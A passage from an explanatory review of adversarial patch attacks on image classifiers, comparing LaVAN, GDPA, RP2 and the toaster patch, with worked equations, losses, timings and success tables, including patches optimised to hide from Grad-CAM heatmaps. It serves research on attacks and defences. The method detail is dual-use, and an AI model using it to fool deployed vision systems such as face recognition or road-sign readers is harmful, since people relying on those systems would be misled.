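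### Some targets are much easier than others

The average for image-domain patches hides large differences between target classes. The team made 14 of these patches, each for a different target, and tabulated each target's average score for each source class. For eight of the source classes, alphabetically from rapeseed to wing, the easiest target averaged between 0.97 and 0.99. Two of the hardest averaged only 0.19 across the same eight classes and never exceeded 0.5 for any of them.

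The source class mattered less than the target class. Averaged over the 14 targets, the scores ranged from 0.58 for turnstiles to 0.82 for wings. These differences are also less certain, because only 100 test images supplied all the source classes and a row of the table may depend on very few pictures. Since success varied more with the target, an attacker who can choose it can do much better than the overall rate, while one who needs a particular label may do much worse.

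The first version of the paper described the patches as looking like static, but the revised version finds that they resemble the target class, with recognisable fur, eyes and beaks in some of them. This resemblance is relevant to a disagreement about why patches work.

### Does the patch outshine the object?

Brown and colleagues offered an explanation in their paper on the toaster patch. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct in training, so a classifier has to learn which item is the most prominent, or salient. A patch exploits this by being much more salient to the network than any real object. They prefaced this explanation with "We believe" and did not test it directly. They predicted from it that a network that labels each part of a scene separately should detect a toaster where the patch is and label everything else as before.

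Karmon and colleagues tested the explanation by trying to repair patched images. They computed the gradient with respect to every pixel, changed the whole image step by step until the network gave the source label again, and added up the absolute changes at each pixel. They reasoned that if the network responded most to the patch, the largest changes should be inside it. They also repeated the procedure to lower the target's score without trying to raise the source's.

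The maps varied between images. In a patched picture of a killer whale that the classifier labelled "baseball" with 86% confidence, many of the changes were inside the patch, but many others strengthened features of the whale's body. In a patched picture of a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the changes were concentrated on and around the front of the car, and almost none were inside the patch.

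To measure this, the team used the universal patches in the bottom right corner, with 1,400 images for each domain. For every image, they found the 42-by-42 window with the largest repair changes and checked whether it overlapped the patch at all. They ranked the windows once by the largest single change and once by the sum of changes.

| Patch | Repair goal | Overlap, by largest change | Overlap, by sum |
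|---|---|---|---|
| Network domain | raise the source | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Network domain | lower the target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Image domain | raise the source | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Image domain | lower the target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window of this size chosen at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, since 1,764 of its 66,564 possible positions do so. Most of the results are well below that. When windows were ranked by sum, however, the most active one overlapped the image-domain patches about twice as often as expected by chance. Chance may also be too high a baseline for a corner, where gradients could be weak with or without a patch.

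Karmon and colleagues concluded that the network does not recognise the patch as the source of its mistake, and that patches are therefore not especially salient. Their measurements show that these gradient maps are a poor way to find a patch, but they are much weaker evidence of how the attack works.

### What a gradient can show about cause

The network labels the clean image correctly and the patched image incorrectly. The two images differ only inside the patch, so the patch causes the wrong label. A map that leaves out the patch therefore does not show the cause.

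It can do so because a gradient measures the effect of a small change, which may be quite different from the effect of removing something. Suppose the target's score depends on the strength v of some feature in the patch, and equals 10v until v reaches 1, after which it stays at 10. At v = 3, the score is 10 and the gradient is zero, because changing v slightly makes no difference. Yet removing the patch would reduce the score to zero. Real networks are more complicated, but a very strong patch may put them in a similar state.

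The repair test is also limited because it finds the changes that restore the label most readily, and raising the whale's score may be easier than lowering the baseball's. The second repair goal partly addresses this because it aims only to lower the target's score, but it still takes small steps from a state in which the patch already dominates.

In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) used patches to examine this problem with another tool, Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature in a late layer affects a class score, then combines the features into a heatmap of the image. They put a patch covering about 8% of the image in the top left corner of each of 50,000 ImageNet images. With ordinary patches, 76% of the heatmap's total intensity was inside the patch, which seems to strongly support Brown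 and colleagues.

The team then optimised a second kind of patch, adding a penalty for any heatmap intensity inside it. Only 6.8% of the intensity fell inside these patches, less than their share of the area. They still produced the target label in 77.9% of images, compared with almost 100% for the ordinary patches. Grad-CAM therefore highlighted only the ordinary patches, although both kinds caused errors.

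A heatmap can fail to highlight a patch that wasn't designed to evade it. The same team made ordinary universal patches for 20 target classes on another network. The "bus" patch succeeded on 92.6% of images with 0.0% of the heatmap's intensity inside it, and the "plant" patch succeeded on 98.7% with 1.1%. Most of the other patches stood out clearly in the heatmap. LaVAN's sports car may be a similar case, although it involved a different network and a different map.

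Covering parts of the image is a more direct test, because it measures how the score changes when something is removed. When Subramanya and colleagues slid a small black box over images containing patches optimised to escape Grad-CAM, 31.6% of the resulting map was inside the patch. That is nearly four times the patch's share of the area, so the test still partly revealed these patches.

The best evidence on salience comes from measurements of a network's internal features. Yu and colleagues ran the LaVAN attack on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, with patches covering 5% of the image. Each layer of the network represents each position in the image as a list of numbers called a feature vector. The team measured how much the patch changed the vectors at its own position, relative to the average length of the vectors in the clean image. This ratio rose from 1.05 in an early stage of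 the network to 3.39 in the last.

Long vectors matter because the network averages over all positions just before it computes the logits. For example, suppose a final layer has 16 positions. Twelve show the object and each contributes 2 to the source class's score, while the patch influences the other four, which each contribute 7 to the target class's score. The averages are 1.5 for the source and 1.75 for the target, so the network predicts the target even though the patch influences only a quarter of the positions. When Yu and colleagues limited the length of the vectors, the network labelled more than half of the patched images correctly, which suggests that long vectors help cause the misclassification.

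This is close to what Brown and colleagues intended. Gradient maps can also locate the patch better than Karmon and colleagues' test implies. Naseer and colleagues tried a defence that uses a saliency map to locate the patch and then alters that region. It raised accuracy on LaVAN images from 11.00% to 67.70%, so the map must often have marked the right place.

Brown and colleagues' explanation seems the better account of how a universal patch overrides the object, at least in networks that average over positions, as Inception v3 also does. It is less complete for patches made for a single image, which stopped working without some of their original surroundings. The ResNet-50 measurements also used patches more than twice the size of LaVAN's, so they do not establish what happens with a 2% patch on Inception v3.

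### LaVAN was not a printed attack

Karmon and colleagues write that they "do not attempt to produce a physical attack", but some later papers wrongly credit LaVAN with a physical test. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, list it with RP2 as an example of studies that printed patches to fool real-world systems. Yu and colleagues cite it, less specifically, among attacks on real-world computer vision systems.

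LaVAN's universal version resembles the toaster patch, which Brown and colleagues did print, so the two are easy to confuse. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* distinguishes them and attributes physical results only to the toaster patch.

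## GDPA: a network that generates the patch and its position

When LaVAN attacks a single image, it starts with a blank patch and adjusts it for up to 10,000 epochs, then repeats the process for each new image. Li and Ji's Generative Dynamic Patch Attack (GDPA) instead trains a second network, the generator, on a few thousand images. The generator can then produce a patch for a new image in a single pass, with no further optimisation.

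The generator also chooses where the patch goes. In RP2 a person drew the stickers by hand, and LaVAN's positions were random. Li and Ji reasoned that classifiers rely on different regions in different images, so the weakest spot should vary too. An earlier method, the Rectangular Occlusion Attack (ROA), tried a grey rectangle at many positions, kept the one that raised the classifier's loss most, and then optimised a pattern there. Li and Ji object that the best place for a grey rectangle may not be the best place for the finished pattern, so GDPA learns the position and the pattern together.

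### One photograph through the generator

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a face photograph of 224 by 224. To generate the patch and its position, GDPA first passes the photograph x through an encoder, G<sub>E</sub>, a convolutional network that condenses it into a list of features. Two decoders take these features as input. The pattern decoder, G<sub>P</sub>, outputs 7,500 numbers, three for each pixel of the patch, and the location decoder, G<sub>L</sub>, outputs two. Each decoder is a single fully connected layer, so every output is a weighted sum of all the features.

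Such sums can be any size. GDPA limits them with the tanh function, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1:

pattern = 0.5 × tanh(G<sub>P</sub>(G<sub>E</sub>(x))) + 0.5

l<sub>x</sub>, l<sub>y</sub> = tanh(G<sub>L</sub>(G<sub>E</sub>(x)) / β)

The first equation maps an output of 1 to a colour value of 0.88, and an output of −2 to 0.02. Every value falls between 0 and 1, so all GDPA patches are image-domain patches, the weaker of LaVAN's two kinds.

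The second equation gives the position, measured from the centre of the image. The constant β is 3,000 in the main experiments. If the location decoder outputs 1,500 and −3,000, dividing by β gives 0.5 and −1, and tanh turns these into 0.46 and −0.76.

GDPA then surrounds the pattern with zeros to make an array as large as the photograph, p<sub>center</sub>, with the pattern in the middle. It also builds a mask, m<sub>center</sub>, with ones in the same central square and zeros elsewhere. It shifts both by the same displacement and blends the result into the photograph:

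m = α × Translate(m<sub>center</sub>, l<sub>x</sub>, l<sub>y</sub>)

p = Translate(p<sub>center</sub>, l<sub>x</sub>, l<sub>y</sub>)

x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p

The last line is LaVAN's replacement formula, except that the mask can hold any value from 0 to 1. The constant α sets how opaque the patch is. With α = 1, the patch replaces the pixels underneath. With α = 0.6, a pixel of 0.2 under a pattern value of 0.9 becomes 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62.

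### How far the patch can move

The published formula for the shift is probably wrong. For each pixel x<sup>t</sup> of the shifted array, it gives the place x<sup>s</sup> in the original array from which to copy the value:

x<sup>s</sup> = x<sup>t</sup> + (w′/2) × l<sub>x</sub>

The vertical formula is the same, with h′ in place of w′. The paper defines w′ and h′ as the width and height of the patch. Under that definition, a 50-pixel patch could move at most 25 pixels from the centre, because l<sub>x</sub> never exceeds 1. A centred patch has 87 pixels of photograph on each side, so it would stay at least 62 pixels from the edge.

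Li and Ji's results contradict this. They report that patches end up in the corners when β is too small. They also tested a 32-pixel patch at 25 fixed positions, with coordinates from −0.8 to 0.8. On the literal reading, all 25 positions would be within 13 pixels of the centre in each direction and the patches would overlap heavily, yet the success rate was above 70% at some positions and below 10% at others.

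The formula makes sense if w′ is the width of the image. The paper makes the same slip elsewhere, giving the blending mask the dimensions w′ by h′ although the mask has to be the same size as the image. If w′ is 224 instead of 50, the largest shift is 112 pixels, which puts the centre of the patch on the edge of the image. In a corner, only a quarter of the patch would be visible.

The sign is also unexpected, because a positive l<sub>x</sub> shifts the patch left. Each pixel takes its value from a point further right, which moves the contents to the left. This doesn't affect the attack, because the generator can learn either convention.

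### Why the position has a gradient

Training the location decoder requires knowing how the loss changes when the patch moves slightly. If shifts were rounded to whole pixels, shifts of 0.3 and 0.4 pixels would both become zero and produce the same image, so the gradient would be zero. At 0.5 the patch would jump by a full pixel.

GDPA avoids rounding by using bilinear interpolation, which it takes from the earlier Spatial Transformer Networks. When the formula points between pixels, interpolation takes an average of the neighbouring pixels, weighted towards the nearer ones. For example, shifting the one-dimensional mask (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) half a pixel to the left gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The new second pixel copies from halfway between the old second and third, which are 0 and 1, and the new fourth copies from halfway between the old fourth and fifth, which are 1 and 0.

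A shift of 0.6 would give (0, 0.6, 1, 0.4, 0, 0). The extra tenth of a pixel adds 0.1 to the second pixel and takes 0.1 from the fourth. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 3 for each unit of mask on the second pixel and by 1 for each unit on the fourth. The move then raises the loss by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the gradient with respect to the shift is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. An untargeted attacker, who wants a higher loss, should move the patch further left. The computer passes this gradient back through the tanh and the location decoder to the encoder, and adjusts the weights of all three parts of the generator.

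This gradient only describes the patch's immediate surroundings. A patch on the cheek gets no direct signal to move to an eye 60 pixels away, even if that would be a far better place. The generator has to find good regions through many small moves over many training images, whereas ROA's exhaustive search compares distant positions directly.

Interpolation also slightly darkens the edge of the patch. GDPA interpolates both the mask and the zero-padded pattern, so a half-covered pixel has half the mask value and half the pattern's colour, and multiplying them leaves a quarter of the colour. With a pattern value of 0.8 over an image pixel of 0.6, the published equations give 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, while an even blend would give 0.7. This hardly matters on a 50-pixel patch, but the smallest road-sign patches measured only 3 by 3 pixels. If such a patch moves half a pixel both horizontally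 and vertically, it touches 16 pixels and fully covers only four.

### Losses and training

With J for the cross-entropy, f for the victim model and y for the true class, the untargeted attack trains the generator G to solve

arg min<sub>G</sub> −J(f(x′), y)

which drives down the probability of the true class. For a targeted attack with target class y*, the aim is

arg min<sub>G</sub> J(f(x′), y*)

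In both cases, training updates only the generator's weights and does not change the victim model. The gradient still has to pass through the victim model, so this is a white-box attack, and *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) classes it as one. After training, though, the generator can make patches without access to the victim model.

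The untargeted loss has a weakness that RP2's targeted loss avoids. Suppose one set of generator weights leaves the true class with a probability of 0.4 in each of two photographs, with the other 0.6 going to a single wrong class. Both attacks succeed, and the average loss is 0.92. Another set leaves the true class at 0.9 in one photograph and 0.01 in the other. Only one attack succeeds, but the average loss is 2.36, so training, which maximises this loss, favours the second set. The logarithm stopped RP2 from neglecting a difficult photograph, but in the untargeted loss it rewards pushing an already successful attack further. It is unclear how much this weakens GDPA in practice, since each photograph gets its own patch and the two compete only through the generator's shared weights.

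Li and Ji trained generators for three datasets. The accuracies in the table are those of the victim models on clean images.

| Dataset | Victim model | Clean accuracy | Generator's training images | Evaluation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, ten people | VGGFace network | 98.94% | 3,178 | 470 |
| Traffic Sign, 16 American signs | LISA-CNN | 100% | 3,509 | 40 Stop signs |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | VGG19 | 72.4% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

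Training used the Adam optimiser, as RP2 did, and ran for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images, in batches of 32. The evaluation photographs were not used in training, but the faces belonged to the same ten people, so the VGGFace results do not measure how the generator performs on other people.

The generator takes only the image as input, and its last layer fixes the patch size. An attacker therefore needs a separate generator for every combination of target class, patch size and victim model. The paper's main targeted results use only the first class in each dataset's list as the target: the road sign "AddedLine", the actor Aamir Khan and the tench, a fish. One class per dataset is a small sample, given how much LaVAN's success varied between target classes.

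On faces, the trained generators made patches that look like eyes, noses and mouths and placed them close to the real ones. The ImageNet patches had recognisable content only in targeted attacks. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* also found that GDPA usually placed patches on key facial features. That paper tested GDPA on three other face-recognition networks, and its figures imply that, before any defence, attacks meant to avoid recognition succeeded 100% of the time on FaceNet, 88% on ArcFace50 and 73% on CosFace50. GDPA therefore works on face networks other than the one Li and Ji designed their tests for, though less reliably on some.

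### The constant that controls the position

The location decoder adds up many features, so its raw outputs can be large. If β is too small, the tanh saturates. With β = 100, an output of 1,500 is divided down to 15, and tanh(15) is 1 to twelve decimal places. The patch goes to the edge, and because the tanh is almost flat there, practically no gradient remains to bring it back. If β is too large, the patch stays near the centre. With β = 7,000, the same output gives 0.21.

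Li and Ji tested six values in untargeted attacks on VGGFace, with patches covering 5% of the image:

| β | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 15.6% | 20.8% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

The two lowest values make the attack ineffective. This may be partly because the faces fill the middle of these cropped photographs, and partly because a patch centred on a corner would lose three quarters of its area.

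The choice of β makes almost no difference from 1,000 upwards. Half a percentage point is only two or three of the 470 photographs, so 3,000 is a safe setting but has no clear advantage over the others. The paper warns that a large β probably makes training ineffective, yet the rate at 7,000 was still 87.9%, with most patches near the centre. For a patch of this size on a cropped face, choosing a position for each photograph evidently works little better than putting the patch in the middle. The paper does not repeat this test with smaller patches, for which the exact position should matter more.

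### Opacity

The success rate on VGGFace rises with α for every patch size. For patches covering 5% or 10% of the image, it is close to its maximum at α = 0.6, so a large patch can be partly transparent and still work.

Li and Ji write that a small α can make patches imperceptible to people, but they did not test this with observers. At α = 0.6, a white pattern turns a black pixel into a fairly light grey of 0.6, which is easy to see. Partial transparency is also awkward to reproduce with a sticker, because ordinary stickers are opaque and the colour of a translucent one depends on the surface behind it.

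GDPA-ADV, a modified version of GDPA, drops the patch and covers the whole image with faint noise. The tests limited the change in each colour value to 6, 8 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 6, GDPA-ADV succeeded on 82.6% of VGGFace images, against 81.5% for projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard step-by-step method for faint noise. With a limit of 10, GDPA-ADV succeeded on 98.2% and PGD on 97.8%. A generator can therefore match step-by-step optimisation of faint noise, although a third method, PI-FGSM, did better than both in most of the tests.

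### A small pattern or a full-size one

GDPA could skip the padding step if the pattern decoder produced p directly, as an array the size of the photograph, and the mask selected part of it. Li and Ji tried this and found it much worse:

| Dataset | Full-size pattern | Small pattern, then shifted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.8% | 96.3% | 32.5 |
| VGGFace | 24.9% | 46.3% | 21.4 |
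| Traffic Sign | 69.7% | 87.9% | 18.2 |

Li and Ji suggest that the full-size array is harder to optimise because it has more values. For a patch covering 1% of a face photograph, the small pattern has 1,587 values and the full-size array has 150,528. The mask may explain more of the difficulty than the number of values does. It multiplies everything outside the patch by zero, so in any one training image only about 1% of the full-size values affect the loss and receive a gradient. If the patch moves, it uncovers values that training has hardly changed. This would also explain why a full-size output works well in GDPA-ADV, where every pixel affects the loss for every image.

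The ablation's 87.9% Traffic Sign rate for the small pattern does not match the main results. The small pattern's VGGFace and ImageNet rates equal the main results for untargeted patches covering 1% of the image, but the main Traffic Sign rate at that size is 39.6%, and no other patch size gives 87.9%. The ablation may have used a different patch size or different images. Neither 39.6% nor 87.9% can come from a single pass over the stated test set of 40 Stop signs, which can only produce multiples of 2.5%. The small pattern is very likely the better design, because it does much better on all three datasets, but the size of its advantage on road signs is uncertain.

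### How soon training pays for itself

The paper describes GDPA as 40 to 50 times faster than competing attacks. The paper's timings cover attacks on all 470 VGGFace test images, with 50 optimisation steps per image for PGD and both versions of ROA. ROA-Exh tries positions across the whole image, while ROA-Grad first uses gradients to narrow the search.

| Method | Time for 470 images | Time per image | Images needed to repay one hour of training |
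|---|---|---|---|
| GDPA | 2.76 s | 0.006 s | – |
| PGD | 108.31 s | 0.230 s | about 16,000 |
| ROA-Grad | 129.42 s | 0.275 s | about 13,400 |
| ROA-Exh | 248.82 s | 0.529 s | about 6,900 |

GDPA was 39 times as fast as PGD, 47 times as fast as ROA-Grad and 90 times as fast as ROA-Exh. These ratios exclude the time spent training GDPA's generator, which the other methods do not need. They also depend on the choice of 50 steps, since an attack that needed only ten would take roughly a fifth of the time.

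The last column follows from a short calculation. Let C be the training time, g the time GDPA then takes per image, and s the time per image for a step-by-step attack. For N images, GDPA takes C + gN and the other attack takes sN. GDPA is faster overall when

N > C / (s − g)

Against PGD, s − g is 0.225 seconds, so each hour of training pays for itself after about 16,000 images.

Li and Ji do not report C, but their settings allow a rough estimate. Thirty epochs over 3,178 photographs make 95,340 training passes. Each pass runs the generator once, which takes about 0.0059 seconds, and calculates a gradient through the victim model, which takes roughly as long as one PGD step, or 0.0046 seconds. Training would therefore take about 1,000 seconds, and GDPA would need to attack at least 4,450 images before its total time fell below PGD's. That is more than nine times the number of images in the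 test set. The true number is probably higher, because training also calculates gradients through the generator. If that takes twice as long as running the generator forwards, a common rule of thumb, the break-even point is about 9,400 images. Both estimates assume that the measured times carry over to training on the same hardware.

An attacker who needs several generators has to train each one. If q generators take equally long to train, GDPA saves time only when the total number of images exceeds qC / (s − g). An attacker with only a few photographs would do better to optimise the patches directly. GDPA's speed is also unnecessary if a universal patch will do, since pasting a finished patch into a new image takes almost no time.

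GDPA's speed matters most when a program has to attack the same kind of image repeatedly. The main case is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which presents a benchmark dataset of patches, names GDPA as a good candidate for adversarial training because it runs quickly. The classifier changes during this process, so the generator must keep training beyond the first 30 epochs.

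### Static mode

GDPA can also work with a fixed position. In this static mode, the attacker sets l<sub>x</sub> and l<sub>y</sub> by hand and the generator supplies only the pattern. The pattern still changes from one image to the next, so the patch is not universal.

The 25 fixed positions mentioned above come from a test of static mode on VGGFace, with patches covering 2% of the image. The best position, near the eyes, gave an untargeted success rate of 73.9%, compared with 76.4% when the generator chose the position for each photograph. The difference is about 12 of 470 photographs, which could be due to chance. Picking the best of 25 positions after seeing the results also slightly inflates the figure for static mode. On these aligned faces, a good fixed position worked nearly as well as the learned ones, but a bad one made the attack nearly useless.

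### No printed patches

Li and Ji introduce patch attacks with the example of a sticker on a traffic sign, but they report no test with a printed patch.

The method would need several changes before such a test made sense. The loss has no term for printable colours, and training does not average over random angles, sizes or lighting. *ImageNet-Patch* lists location as the only transformation GDPA handles. Li and Ji note that the same mechanism could learn to rotate, stretch or shear the patch, but leave this to future work. That extension would only let the generator choose a better shape for a given image; it would not make the printed patch withstand changes of viewpoint, as EOT is meant to do.

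A more basic difficulty is that GDPA makes a new pattern and chooses a new position for every image, but a printed sticker stays the same as the camera moves. To print a GDPA patch, an attacker would have to pick the output for one frame and hope it worked in the others, which GDPA's training does not optimise for. The attacker could instead change the pattern as the scene changes, for example by showing it on a screen. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) pursue this kind of attack with DynamicPAE, a generator that adapts its pattern to what the attacker observes, and describe it as the first generative framework for physical attacks that respond to a scene in real time.

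## Threat models, loss functions and head-to-head results

RP2, LaVAN and GDPA solve different problems for attackers in different positions, which makes their published success rates hard to compare.

| | RP2 | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the victim model | White-box | White-box | White-box during training, none afterwards |
| Knowledge of the scene | Photographs of the object from many distances and angles | The exact image and position, or 100 sample images for a universal patch | A few thousand similar images for training, then each image to be attacked |
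| Where the patch may lie | On the object's surface | Anywhere in principle, near a corner in the main tests | Wherever the generator puts it |
| Number of regions | Usually several | One square | One square |
| Reuse of the pattern | One pattern for one object in many views | One image, or universal | A new pattern for every image |
| Loss | Targeted cross-entropy | Target's logit minus source's logit | Targeted or untargeted cross-entropy |
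| Search variable | Colours inside a hand-drawn mask | Colours inside a square | Weights of the generator |
| Robustness terms | Average over real and synthetic views, printability score, penalty on size | Random images and positions, in the universal version only | None for viewpoint or printing |
| Cost per new image | None for the same object, a new optimisation for another object | Up to 10,000 iterations, or none for a universal patch | One pass through the generator, after training |
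| Printed and photographed | Yes | No | No |

### What the attacker has to control

All three attacks are white-box, which describes the attacker's knowledge of the model, but they require different kinds of access to its input. For RP2, the attacker must put a sticker on the physical sign. For GDPA and the single-image version of LaVAN, the attacker must obtain the exact image and alter it before the classifier receives it. A universal LaVAN patch works on images the attacker has never seen, but someone must still insert it into the image file.

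Digital patches are most realistic as a threat where people submit their own images. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), a paper on barely visible patches, gives face recognition as an example because much of it operates in digital environments. Even there, a white-box attacker needs the weights of a model that probably runs on someone else's server.

Eykholt and colleagues justify the white-box assumption for cars by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of the vehicle's model. Stickers designed on this surrogate would have to transfer to the real model, and the team did not test that with printed stickers.

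### Three losses on one example

Suppose a three-class classifier gives the source class a logit of 5 and the target and third classes logits of 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 98.7%, 0.7% and 0.7%.

Now suppose the patch lowers the source's logit by 3.72 and raises the target's by the same amount. The logits become 1.28, 3.72 and 0, and the probabilities 7.8%, 90.0% and 2.2%.

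The table shows the gradient of each attacker's objective with respect to the three logits, at both points. In its next step, each attacker tries to raise the logits with positive gradients and lower those with negative gradients.

| Objective | Source | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start: source at 98.7%** | | | |
| LaVAN's logit difference | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | −0.987 | +0.993 | −0.007 |
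| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.013 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| **Later: target at 90%** | | | |
| LaVAN's logit difference | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | −0.078 | +0.100 | −0.022 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.922 | +0.900 | +0.022 |

The gradient at a pixel is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that pixel's effect on the logit.

As with the toaster patch, targeted cross-entropy starts out about as strong as LaVAN's objective and then weakens, here to about a tenth of that strength. Untargeted cross-entropy starts with a gradient on the source logit 75 times smaller than LaVAN's, but by the end its gradient is nearly as large. The initial gradient is even smaller when the classifier is more confident, and would be only about 0.0001 if the source logit were 10 instead of 5.

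The untargeted loss also begins by raising the scores of both wrong classes equally. Once one class scores higher, it receives nearly all of the further increase, so a small early difference can decide which wrong label the attack produces.

RP2 and GDPA both use Adam, which adjusts its step size to recent gradients, so a small gradient does not necessarily mean slow progress. But Adam cannot correct the balance between photographs that share one update. With the untargeted loss, the gradient that lowers the source logit is about 70 times as large for a photograph at the later point as for one at the starting point. GDPA's generator therefore learns most from photographs on which it already fools the classifier, the weakness seen earlier in the loss values. With RP2's targeted loss, photographs on which the attack still fails have about ten times the influence of the others.

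The shrinking gradient also affects RP2's penalty on the size of the perturbation. Suppose a pattern of strength s adds s to the target's logit and adds a penalty of λs. As s increases, the targeted loss falls at a rate of 1 minus the target's probability, so the optimiser stops strengthening the pattern when that rate equals λ. With λ = 0.3, it stops at 70% confidence. Under LaVAN's objective, the rate would always be 1, so the same penalty would never stop the pattern from growing. LaVAN instead uses a confidence threshold to decide when to stop.

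LaVAN's objective is closer to cross-entropy than it looks. Dutta and Zhang minimise the target's cross-entropy minus the source's, each with an adjustable weight, plus a penalty for visible changes. If the two weights are equal, the softmax denominators cancel and the cross-entropy difference reduces to the source's logit minus the target's (in the example, initially 5.013 − 0.013 = 5). Minimising this is the same as maximising LaVAN's logit difference.

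### GDPA against LaVAN

Li and Ji compared GDPA with LaVAN on three datasets, using digital patches that covered about 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the image. Each cell gives LaVAN's success rate first and GDPA's second, in per cent.

| Dataset and goal | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Sign, untargeted | 33.4 / 39.6 | 58.7 / 64.1 | 85.1 / 91.3 | 93.9 / 94.3 |
| Traffic Sign, targeted | 32.2 / 33.9 | 48.1 / 50.4 | 80.9 / 77.5 | 89.9 / 92.8 |
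| VGGFace, untargeted | 31.9 / 46.3 | 42.7 / 76.4 | 56.3 / 88.4 | 92.0 / 99.5 |
| VGGFace, targeted | 37.8 / 50.5 | 57.9 / 83.4 | 67.2 / 95.5 | 94.6 / 99.8 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 89.2 / 96.3 | 92.8 / 96.9 | 97.8 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 86.3 / 89.3 | 93.8 / 94.4 | 99.7 / 99.6 | 99.8 / 99.9 |

GDPA did better than LaVAN in 21 of the 24 cells. LaVAN did better on Traffic Sign with targeted 5% patches, and by 0.1 points on ImageNet with untargeted 10% patches and targeted 5% patches. ROA, the method that starts from a grey rectangle, beat GDPA only in untargeted attacks on VGGFace with 10% patches, by 99.6% to 99.5%.

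The face results are the strongest evidence for GDPA. Its lead of 33.7 points with untargeted 2% patches is about 158 of the 470 test photographs. On Traffic Sign, the largest gap in either direction is 6.2 points, or two or three signs if the test set was the stated 40 Stop signs. On ImageNet, there is little room for a difference once the patch covers 5% of the image.

In the face results, GDPA and LaVAN both have higher targeted than untargeted success rates at every patch size. This is odd because a targeted attack that makes the classifier mistake one person for another also counts as an untargeted success, so a well-optimised untargeted attack should do at least as well. Part of the gap may come from photographs of the target himself, about a tenth of the test set, if Li and Ji counted those as targeted successes. Removing them would still leave GDPA's targeted rate at about 82% for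 2% patches, against 76.4% for the untargeted attack. Another plausible cause for GDPA is that untargeted cross-entropy gives small gradients at first when the classifier is confident. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition might therefore do better with a targeted attack.

Li and Ji give no formula for the success rate. This omission matters most on ImageNet, where their victim model mislabels 27.6% of the clean images. If the untargeted rate includes those images, a patch that did nothing would score 27.6%. RP2's success rate excludes images that the model mislabels when clean.

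### Fifty iterations

Li and Ji gave LaVAN 50 iterations, whereas Karmon and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 in their single-image experiments. The table therefore compares a trained generator with a short run of LaVAN, and does not show which attack is stronger when both run to completion.

Li and Ji describe the universal version of LaVAN, but they probably ran a version that optimises a separate patch for each image. Fifty steps could hardly produce a universal patch that succeeds on 89% of ImageNet.

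If so, the two attacks' use of the victim model can be compared directly. LaVAN needs one gradient calculation through the model per iteration, and GDPA needs one per training image in each of its 30 epochs. On VGGFace, GDPA's training takes about 203 calculations per test photograph, roughly four times LaVAN's 50. On Traffic Sign, it takes about 2,630 per test sign, more than 50 times LaVAN's figure. On ImageNet, the training is spread over 50,000 test images, so GDPA needs only six calculations per image, yet it still beat LaVAN by 7.1 points with untargeted 1% patches. LaVAN's short run may explain much of the gap on faces, but GDPA's lead on ImageNet cannot be explained by more computation per image.

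Other experiments confirm that the number of iterations matters. With patches covering 6% of an ImageNet image, the success rate of Dutta and Zhang's attack rose from 86.0% after 500 iterations to 94.2% after 1,000 and 98.6% after 3,500. Their attack is slower than most because it also optimises the patch for invisibility, so LaVAN's success rate would probably level off sooner.

Li and Ji's paper contains a second set of LaVAN results that does not match the first. To prepare for tests of defences, they measured an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy on images with LaVAN patches. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 41.4% with 1% patches and to 0.7% with 2% patches. If the patches corrected no wrong labels, LaVAN succeeded on 46% and 99% of the correctly labelled images, whereas the main table gives 89.2% and 92.8%. The clean accuracy also differs from the 72.4% given for the main victim model,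 so the model or the images may have changed. Relying on a single LaVAN figure from this paper could misstate the attack's success rate by tens of percentage points.

Later papers use the name "LaVAN" for quite different attack setups. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) trains a universal patch for at most 100 iterations in one set of tests and makes a separate patch for each image in another.

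### Later comparisons favour LaVAN

Dutta and Zhang compared their own attack, IAP, with LaVAN, GDPA and Google Patch, their name for the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues. They used 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet images, one from each class, and the same 470 VGGFace test photographs as Li and Ji. Every patch measured 84 by 84 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, or 14% of the area. They state that they stopped optimising a patch after 1,000 iterations or at 90% confidence in the target class, whichever came first.

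IAP first looks for a position, such as a busy texture, where changes affect the classifier but people are unlikely to notice them. It then adjusts a pixel's three colour values together, which keeps its basic colour. Masked PGD, another attack in the comparison, adds ordinary faint noise only within the patch, changing values by at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

All the attacks were targeted and digital. Each cell gives two success rates, in per cent. The first is for ImageNet, with "toaster" as the target, and the second is the average for three target people on VGGFace.

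| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin Tiny | Swin Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 99.1 / 97.7 | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 99.1 | 97.9 / 97.9 |
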